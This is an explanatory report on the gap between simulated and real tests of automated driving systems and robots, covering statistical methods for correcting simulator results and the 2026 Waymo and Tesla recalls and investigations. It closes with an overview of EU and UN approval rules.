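Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two errors. A simulator creates *false confidence* if the system passes a test in simulation but fails it in reality, which can leave a dangerous fault in the software. It creates a *false alarm* if the system fails in simulation but passes in reality, and developers then waste time looking for a fault that exists only in the simulator.

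In an invented example, a developer runs 100 scenarios both ways:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 80 | 8 |
| Fails in simulation | 8 | 4 |

The failure rate is 12% in both simulation and reality, and the results agree in 84 of the 100 scenarios. But the simulator misses 8 of the 12 real failures, and 8 of the 12 failures it shows are false alarms. So neither a matching failure rate nor a high rate of agreement means that a simulator finds the right failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole table.

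Reducing one error can increase the other. If the developer requires simulated cars to stay further from pedestrians, fewer dangerous cars will pass, but more safe ones will fail.

### What researchers have measured

Most research on the reality gap tries to reduce it. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a database of scientific publications in May 2026 and selected 235 studies on automated driving from 4,195 results. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap, and 76 of the 179 also measure it. The remaining 56 studies only measure it.

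The researchers also recorded which of four kinds of measurement each study used: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as crashes. Only 61 studies used more than one kind, and only three used all four. Sensor data and perception were the most common, with 107 studies, while 34 measured safety outcomes.

Realistic images do not guarantee a correct test result. A difference between simulation and reality changes the result only if it changes the car's driving enough to turn a pass into a failure. Better shadows may not affect the steering, but a tiny timing error can change the result. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes and stops half a metre short of a pedestrian. If the real car's brakes act 0.05 seconds later, it travels a metre further and hits the pedestrian, even if every simulated image was perfect.

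Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the 235 studies traced a difference all the way to a changed test result. They searched only peer-reviewed papers in English from 2018 onwards, so they left out companies' unpublished tests.

People who work on testing also see the gap as a problem. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and identified seven needs, including bridging the gap between simulated and real tests. The survey is weak evidence of how common this view is in industry, because 59% of participants worked at research institutes and only 206 people responded to 5,200 emails.

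### A small car and its digital twin

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small car with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks. They then repeated the tests with its *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings, and compared the results.

They tested two kinds of driving software. One was a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, trained on 50 real laps of the track in the main room. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles with the depth sensor, plans a path around them and follows it. Each ran in up to four kinds of test:

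- **Simulation:** the car, the sensor data and the surroundings are all virtual.
- **Vehicle in the loop:** the real car moves, but its software receives simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car uses its real sensors, and a program inserts virtual obstacles into the sensor data.
- **Real test:** everything is real.

The table shows the number of failed runs, meaning that the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

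| Software and track | Real | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulator caused false alarms for the camera network near the bend. It caused false confidence for the same network in the unfamiliar room and for the modular system near the bend. Neither system failed in any kind of test when the obstacles were in easier positions on the main room's track. The modular system also passed every run in the unfamiliar room.

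With numbers this small, chance would produce a difference as large as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 less than 1% of the time, but differences as large as the other two about 8% to 10% of the time. The experiment shows that both errors can occur with a carefully built twin, but it covers only three arrangements of obstacles on two tracks, which is too few to show how often they occur.

The twin travelled 30% further than the real car with the same throttle commands, and its left turns had an average radius of about 1 metre instead of 1.8. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these motion errors because the real car did the driving. The camera network still failed all five runs near the bend, so the simulated images probably caused the failures.

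When the researchers bypassed the modular system's depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. The typical separation between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. Sensing errors had therefore caused the real failures, and the simulated sensor was too accurate to reproduce them.

Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every case, but it requires the real car to drive in a real place, so it can't run faster than real time. It also keeps the light and weather of that place, so an engineer could add a virtual pedestrian to a sunny street but couldn't make the street dark or rainy. The car was small and drove indoors, so the results may not apply to a full-size car on a road.

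*Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier study, compared a small physical car with its simulated twin and also found important differences, even though the twin was faithful to the car. Some kinds of test gave the same result in the simulator and in reality, so engineers could skip the physical version. For other kinds, the driving network's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what would happen in reality.

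### When simulators disagree

Engineers without a real car can still compare one simulator with another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of driver-assistance software in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Lambertenghi and colleagues' review of 235 studies cites it as evidence that different simulators can produce different results for the same system. In the *SimFusion* experiments described earlier, the detailed and simple simulators also rarely agreed on which scenarios ended in failure.

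One response is to trust a failure more if it appears in two simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tests lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators, which it calls "digital siblings", and gives priority to failures that occur in both. The pair predicted failures on a digital twin of a small car better than either simulator alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares simulators during the search for failures, because a search that uses only one may spend much of its time on failures that would not occur in the other.

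Agreement between simulators helps only if they make different mistakes. If each raises a false alarm in 20% of scenarios and their errors are independent, both will raise one in only 4%. But if neither simulates glare, they will agree that a car is safe at sunset, and a third simulator without glare would not help. The digital-siblings study used a digital twin as its reference, so it does not show how well the pair would predict failures of a real car.

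### When repeated runs disagree

A simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. Testers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with the same settings. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between repeated tests with identical starting conditions and events.

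Estimates of how often repeated runs of the same simulated test give different verdicts vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found one third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky, with causes including bugs and the rendering engine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failed test. The two studies differ in their scenarios and definitions, so neither figure applies to simulators in general.

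The driving software can also make simulated failures hard to reproduce. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures of the Apollo driving system were not completely reproducible, mainly because Apollo did not always behave the same way. The simulator also became slower and less responsive after a large number of tests.

Flaky tests make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If a scenario fails in half of its runs, it has a 50% chance of passing a single run after a software change even if the change did nothing. Eight passes in a row are strong evidence that the change had an effect, because they would happen only 0.4% of the time if the failure rate were still 50%.

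The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests. This makes a dataset cleaner but may remove scenarios in which the system is close to its limits. The small car's modular system failed four of eight real runs on the same track, so the real machine was inconsistent too. A simulator that always produced the same result here would be less realistic than one whose results sometimes differed.

### Correcting the simulated average

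Even if a simulator gets many individual tests wrong, engineers can correct its average by running some of the same tests on the real machine and measuring the average difference. The general method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and it combines many predictions with a few true answers. For example, astronomers can have a computer classify a huge number of galaxies, then correct its totals using a smaller set classified by people.

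Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply this to robot arms. Their method, SureSim, has four steps:

1. Draw a large number of test cases at random from the conditions of interest, such as different objects and starting positions.
2. Build a simulated copy of each case and run the robot's policy in it.
3. Choose some of the cases at random and run them on the real robot too.
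4. Average all the simulated results, then add the average difference between the real and simulated results in the paired cases.

If $f_i$ is the simulated result of case $i$, $y_i$ is the real result, $M$ is the number of simulated cases and $n$ is the number of pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated cases. Engineers run 50 of these cases on the real robot, which succeeds in 70% of them, compared with 82% for the same 50 in simulation. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by 12 percentage points for these 50 cases, and the corrected success rate for all 1,000 is $80 + (70 - 82) = 68\%$.

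The result is lower than the real 70% because the 50 cases were probably slightly easier than average. The simulated robot succeeded in 82% of them but in only 80% of all the cases. This method uses the real tests to correct the simulator's overestimate of the success rate, and the 1,000 simulated cases to correct for chance differences between the 50 tested cases and the average.

This is the control-variate formula from the earlier comparison of fast and slow simulators, with real tests replacing the slow simulator and $\beta$ set to 1. The estimate is therefore correct on average, however inaccurate the simulator is.

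### How precise is the corrected rate?

The uncertainty depends mainly on how often the real and simulated results differ within a pair. In the example, the simulated robot succeeded in 41 of the 50 cases and the real one in 35, so at least six pairs must differ. More can differ if some of the mismatches go the other way. The table shows the approximate margin of error for 95% confidence:

| Pairs with different results | Margin of error |
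|---|---|
| 6 of 50 | ±9 points |
| 8 of 50 | ±11 points |
| 12 of 50 | ±13 points |
| 18 of 50 | ±16 points |
| Real tests alone, without simulation | ±13 points |

With eight mismatches in the 50 pairs, the true success rate is probably between 57% and 79%. Real tests alone would need about 70 runs to be as precise, about 20 more than are needed with the simulator. Even a million simulated cases would leave the margin of error at about 11 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

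These margins assume that the error in the average follows a bell curve, which can be a poor approximation for small samples. SureSim uses a different calculation that gives a valid interval for any number of tests. It requires only that each result lie between fixed limits, such as 0 for failure and 1 for success.

### When simulation adds nothing

With 12 mismatches, the corrected estimate is no more precise than real tests alone, and with 18 it is clearly less precise. If the real and simulated success rates are about the same, this form of the correction improves precision only when the correlation between paired real and simulated results is above about 0.5.

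In the 100 scenarios at the start of this section, the simulator's overall failure rate was exactly right, but this was misleading because the correlation between the simulated and real results was only 0.24. Using these simulated results in the formula would increase the number of real tests needed for the same precision by about 50%. Engineers could give the simulated results less weight by choosing a smaller $\beta$, as with control variates, but even the best value would reduce the number of real tests by only about 6%.

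Badithela and colleagues offer a version that limits the harm from a poor simulator. It calculates one interval with the simulator and another from the real tests alone, then combines them. For 95% confidence overall, the interval with the simulator may miss the true value up to 3.75% of the time and the interval from the real tests up to 1.25%, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%. If the simulator is poor, the engineer still has the interval from the real tests, although it is slightly wider than it would have been without the simulator.

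In tests on two policies for robot arms, one trained for a single task and one adapted from a general-purpose robot model, SureSim needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials than the usual method to get similarly tight limits on the success rate. In one reported case, the reality gap was too large for simulation to help.

A saving of 25% means running 75 real trials instead of 100. This is worthwhile if a simulator already exists, but it may not justify building one, because every test case needs a simulated copy with matching objects, materials and lighting. The researchers acknowledge that setting up such simulations can take a long time.

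Rare failures remain hard to measure even with these savings. Suppose the real and simulated results match in all 50 pairs. By the rule for tests without failures, we can be 95% confident only that mismatches occur in fewer than about 3 in 50 cases, or 6%. Even if only one in a million simulated runs fails, the real failure probability could therefore be several per cent. Showing that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 pairs without a mismatch.

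### Stopping when the answer is clear

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid when the number of tests is fixed in advance. If an engineer recalculates it after every test and stops as soon as the result looks good, the interval will be wrong more than 5% of the time. This is a problem for robot tests because each one takes time, so engineers want to stop as early as possible.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, propose an interval that stays valid whenever the engineer stops. It works like a series of bets. For each possible success rate $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 coin and bets that $m$ is wrong. After each real test, with result $y_t$, the gambler's wealth becomes

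$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(y_t - m)\big)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet. If $m$ is the true rate, the game is fair, so the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 coins is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however long the game lasts. The engineer therefore rules out every value of $m$ whose gambler reaches 20 coins, and the remaining values form the 95% interval.

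The simulator is used to choose the bets. Suppose the true success rate is 80%, and the engineer wants to rule out 50%. If the simulator correctly predicts 80%, Chen and Weng's formula gives a bet of $\lambda = 1.2$. Each success then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. The gambler typically reaches 20 coins after about 16 tests, compared with about 54 with a cautious bet of 0.2.

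If the simulator wrongly predicts a success rate of 20%, the gambler bets in the wrong direction and loses money. The engineer then fails to rule out 50%, and the interval stays wide. But the interval is still valid, because no way of choosing bets in advance can make a fair game profitable on average. Chen and Weng also allow several simulators at once and give more weight to those that have predicted the real results best so far.

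Unlike SureSim, this method doesn't need a simulated copy of each real test, since it uses only the average and spread of each simulator's results. Chen and Weng demonstrate it only on synthetic examples, so nobody knows yet how many real tests it would save. The guarantee also assumes that every real test is an independent draw from the same conditions with the same policy, so an engineer who updates the software halfway through would have to start again.

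### Adding a safety margin

Engineers who need *every* run to be safe, not just the average to be accurate, can measure the largest difference between the simulated and real paths, then require the simulated machine to stay that much further from danger. For example, if the real crop-row vehicle is never more than 0.05 metres from its simulated position, the simulated vehicle must stay within 0.178 metres of the centre line instead of 0.228. If it does, the real vehicle will stay within 0.228 metres.

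This method can require a margin so large that no simulated run could pass. The steady 2-degree camera error from earlier, for example, would require a margin of 0.35 metres.

Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers*, reduce the margin by ignoring differences between the model and the real system that do not affect safety. They consider only cases in which a controller is safe in the model but the real system breaks the requirement, and measure how close the model's path came to the obstacle or to missing its target. A drone flying 2 metres off its predicted path in open air increases the ordinary margin but not theirs.

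The researchers estimate the margin from randomly sampled cases, so it is large enough only with a stated probability. In their drone and car examples, they used a detailed simulator in place of the real system. The examples therefore show that the smaller margin lets engineers approve more environments, but not how large the margin would be for a real drone or car.

### Conditions missing from the real tests

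Both the correction and the safety margin depend on the conditions in which the real tests took place. Suppose all 50 pairs in the earlier example came from clear days, but the robot works in fog 10% of the time. The corrected rate of 68% then applies only to clear weather. Since the success rate in fog could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the overall rate could be from about 61% to 71%, before allowing for the uncertainty in the 68%.

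Simulating fog does not solve this, because nobody has measured the simulator's error in fog. The camera-based detector described earlier scored three to four times as high in simulated fog as in real fog, so the error in fog may be very different from the error in clear weather. Subtracting 12 points from the simulated success rate in fog would be a guess.

Lighting can have a similar effect. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a small number of paired real runs to calibrate simulated results for robot arms. In its tests, the best policy's success rate at grasping a particular part of an object fell from 80% to 15% under severe changes in lighting. A correction measured in ordinary light would not show whether the simulator predicts such a fall correctly.

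Choosing the real tests at random from all working conditions gives a valid estimate of the overall success rate. But if fog occurs in only 1% of cases, 50 tests may well include no fog, so a robot that crashes whenever there is fog could easily pass. The interval for the overall success rate still holds, because such a rare condition can change that rate by at most 1 percentage point.

Engineers can instead run a separate set of pairs in each important condition and weight the corrected results by how often each condition occurs. This gives them an estimate for each condition, such as fog, but it requires many more real tests. With 50 pairs in each of ten conditions, they would need 500 real tests. They would also have to find or create each condition, which is not always possible.

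A correction can also become outdated, because retraining the driving software, replacing a sensor or updating the simulator can change the difference between real and simulated results. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies, recommend working out which earlier comparisons such a change affects and repeating only those. Nobody has yet established how to do this reliably, so they propose experiments that compare partial and full retesting after a known change and count the disagreements that partial retesting misses.

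## What do operators and regulators do about conditions that cannot be predicted?

Nobody can test a machine in every condition, so operators limit the conditions in which it runs, monitor whether it stays within those limits, and make it stop safely if it leaves them. This makes prediction easier, but only if the machine detects the limits while moving and responds correctly. In 2026, US safety files on self-driving cars and driver assistance recorded failures in both detection and response.

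### Limiting the conditions

A machine's operational design domain can limit it to certain places, times of day, weather, types of road and traffic conditions. For example, a robotaxi company might keep its cars to mapped streets in a few cities and take them off the road in dense fog.

In the earlier fog example, a car fails in 1 of 10,000 clear runs and 1 of 100 foggy ones. If 5% of runs are foggy, it fails about 6 times per 10,000 runs. An operator who could keep the car out of all fog would reduce this to 1, and would no longer need to know how the car behaves in fog.

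In practice, fog can form after the car has set out. Let $w$ be the share of runs that meet fog, $m$ the share of those in which the car fails to notice it, and $p_{\text{stop}}$ the chance that breaking off a journey causes a crash. The failure probability is then

$$p = (1-w)\,p_{\text{clear}} + w\,m\,p_{\text{fog}} + w\,(1-m)\,p_{\text{stop}}$$

If the car fails to detect fog in 10% of foggy runs, and 1 in 1,000 early stops ends in a crash, the total is about 1.9 failures per 10,000 runs. Undetected fog and the early stops together cause half of these failures. If the car fails to detect fog in half of foggy runs, the total rises to 3.7 per 10,000.

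Operating limits also don't prevent surprises within them. A car restricted to mapped streets in clear weather can still encounter fallen trees, burst pipes and other drivers' mistakes.

### Why the edges are hard to measure

An engineer can write "no fog with visibility below 250 metres" in a specification, but a moving car cannot measure visibility directly. It could estimate visibility from the contrast of a familiar object. Suppose a road sign 50 metres away has half its normal contrast. The fog formula gives $\alpha = \ln 2 / 50$ and a visibility of about 216 metres, so the car should stop. But if dirt on the sign caused part of the loss and the fog left 60% of the contrast, the true visibility is about 293 metres and the car could have continued.

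Water depth is even harder to judge, because a camera records only the surface of a puddle, which can look much the same at 10 centimetres deep as at 60, and lidar may get no reflection from still water. A car with a detailed map could estimate the depth by comparing the water's edge with the mapped height of the road, unless the flood has washed part of the road away.

Instead of taking these measurements, operators can use substitutes such as rain forecasts and maps of roads that tend to flood. These are available before the car sets out, but they are imprecise. A forecast cannot reliably give the rainfall on one street an hour ahead, so the operator has to close more roads, and for longer, than the flooding would require.

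### Monitoring and safe stops

A *run-time monitor* is software that checks during operation whether conditions are still within the limits. It may detect a specific condition, such as fog, or signs that the sensors are working badly. The uncertainty alarm that Ward and colleagues built for a cable-plugging robot is another kind.

The monitor's threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards, especially for rare conditions. Suppose 10 of every million trips encounter a flooded road, and a monitor detects 99% of the floods and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other trips. It will catch nearly all 10 floods, but it will also stop about 1,000 cars that aren't near one. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but also lets more cars drive into water.

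After an alarm, the system can slow down, ask a person for help or bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, usually a stop out of the way of traffic. At 40 miles per hour on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car needs about 41 metres to stop, so it has to recognise the water from farther away than that. Stopping can also be dangerous if it leaves the car in a fast lane or in rising water.

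### The flooded road in San Antonio

An autonomous car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes such a case. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable, but the car continued at reduced speed. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the car drove into the water. Nobody was hurt.

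In the update equation, the fault was in the controller $g$ rather than the perception network $h$. Waymo's form defines the defect as slowing but not stopping on higher-speed roads after detecting such water. It doesn't give the water's depth or the software's confidence level. A rule to stop for all standing water would probably be unworkable, because the car would stop for every large puddle.

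Waymo restricted its cars' operation the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, but none had to go to a workshop. As a first remedy, Waymo tightened the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher.

This remedy makes cars encounter floods less often but does not change how they respond, so a flood at an unexpected time or place could still cause the original failure. In May, Waymo was still developing a final remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing that final remedy. Waymo told TTNews that it was working on additional software safeguards. It had suspended its San Antonio service and then resumed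 driving there without passengers.

### Closed freeway lanes

The recalls over closed freeway lanes show how a failure can return after a remedy. The spring events below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn ones from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*:

| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes | Waymo's response |
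|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Made a further update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway driving |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second possible cause is a fault in how the software responds, as in the flood.

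Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo's update of 6 November was meant to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Rivers reports that the next day, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless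 vehicles. At the end of November, the only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

Judging whether the June update reduced the failure rate would require the number of closures the cars passed before and after it, which these figures do not include. All 13 listed spring events happened on three dates, so the failures were not independent. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, so one unusual closure can produce several failures within hours. A formula that treats each mile as a separate trial would understate the uncertainty in the failure rate.

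Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for a fault at junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions, then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. To handle this correctly, a car has to retain an instruction after its sensors can no longer detect the person who gave it. Waymo had completed the software update for this fault by 6 November.

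It is also unclear whether an earlier remedy worked for school buses. In November, the regulator began examining why Waymo cars had continued to pass stopped buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

The flood report and the June freeway report do not mention simulation, so they do not show whether Waymo's simulations failed. Waymo may have simulated similar scenes and seen the cars respond correctly, or it may never have simulated them. Its world model can generate a flooded cul-de-sac, but that does not show that anyone had tested a car on a flooded 40 mph road.

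### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

Unlike Waymo's cars, which have no driver to take over, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that depends on warning a person in time when visibility is bad. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor.

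The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

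A late warning is of little use. For example, a car travelling at 25 metres per second needs about 46 metres to stop on a dry road. If the driver takes two seconds to look up and start braking, the car travels another 50 metres first, for a total of 96 metres. If dust hides a stopped vehicle until it is 60 metres away, the warning has to come at least 1.4 seconds before the vehicle becomes visible. The monitor therefore has to react to the dust, without waiting for an obstacle.

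Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla has also said publicly that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March, the regulator did not know when Tesla had introduced the method or which cars had it.

NHTSA continued the investigation in July with 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), due for reply by 12 August. Several concern the limits of the operational design domain, including which visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise and how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. The agency also asks for counts of correct, false and missed alarms, and asks whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking made the system miss more real problems. Another request concerns a 2024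 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The letter also asks Tesla to explain public statements, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this have little reason to be ready to take over in fog.

According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is the step that typically precedes a recall. Just Auto reports that the regulator is also examining six more crashes for a possible link. A failure probability can't be calculated from the nine crashes, because nobody has published how many miles FSD has driven in such conditions. The regulator also found that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

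### What the EU asks of a simulator

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts on defects afterwards. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles and lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulator is credible.

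The credibility assessment considers five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulator can do, and the risks of relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces real data.
- **Correctness:** how sound its data and algorithms are.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** how well it suits the operational design domain and the system under test.

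To demonstrate these, the manufacturer documents the simulator's assumptions and known limits, checks the code, and finds out which inputs affect the results most. It then compares simulated results with real tests and estimates the remaining uncertainty. The assessment covers the whole chain of tools, including the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings.

There is no single numerical limit on the difference between simulation and reality, so the manufacturer has to justify the tolerance it chooses. This is reasonable in principle, since the same error can change the result of one test but not another. The assessment depends on whether the authority has enough expertise to reject a poor justification. The authority should also check which individual tests give different results in simulation and reality, not only the overall failure rate.

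### The UN rules

The United Nations' test method for automated driving does not rely on simulation alone. It starts from a catalogue of traffic scenarios and combines five kinds of evidence, known as pillars:

| Pillar | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Covers many cases, including dangerous ones | May differ from reality |
| Track tests | Use the real car in controlled conditions | Cover few cases |
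| Road tests | Include real traffic and weather | Rarely meet rare events |
| Audit of the manufacturer | Examines how it finds and manages risks | Relies partly on its own documents |
| Monitoring in service | Can reveal conditions that nobody listed | Reveals them after people have been exposed |

Results from one pillar can be used to check another. For instance, track tests show whether the simulator is accurate in a few cases, and a failure on the road can become a new scenario in the catalogue.

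A UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), they take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to test their systems rigorously, submit their safety management to audits, monitor vehicles in service and record data. The required standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, so someone must still judge which risks are reasonable.

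At the same session, the forum approved a *global technical regulation*, a common set of requirements that countries then write into their own law. China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly developed it, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The regulation matters because the United States does not use the approval system that European countries share. China had also drafted a mandatory national standard with test scenarios based on the multi-pillar method, which was going through approval in June, according to 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026).

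### Should regulators approve a system on this evidence?

The first argument for accepting simulation is that there is no alternative. The EU regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for bringing a system to market. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. A hundred cars running day and night would take 34 years, and any major software change could make the result out of date. Regulators also cannot ask a manufacturer to test its car on real children who run into the road.

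A rule that kept Waymo's cars off the road until the company could prove they were safe would probably have led to more injuries, because the cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets.

The counterargument is that simulation cannot supply the missing proof either. As calculated earlier, showing that a simulator rarely misses a failure can take tens of thousands of real tests, and the result applies only to the conditions tested. The manufacturer also usually builds the simulator, chooses the tolerance and benefits from a favourable result. Audits and independent tests reduce this conflict of interest, but an auditor who uses the manufacturer's list of conditions may overlook any that are missing from it.

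The arguments against relying on simulation are strongest when a regulator treats a simulated failure rate as the real one. They are weaker when simulation helps find faults and supports approval for a narrow set of conditions, which the regulator widens as real evidence accumulates. The regulator must also be able to narrow the approval easily, as California did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways without ending their service on city streets.

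Approval in stages also depends on fast and complete reporting, because a regulator cannot narrow the permitted conditions in response to a crash it does not know about. Waymo's safety committee met the day after the seven cars entered the Bay Area construction zone, and it restricted freeway driving. Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the regulator on 27 June 2024, seven months later.
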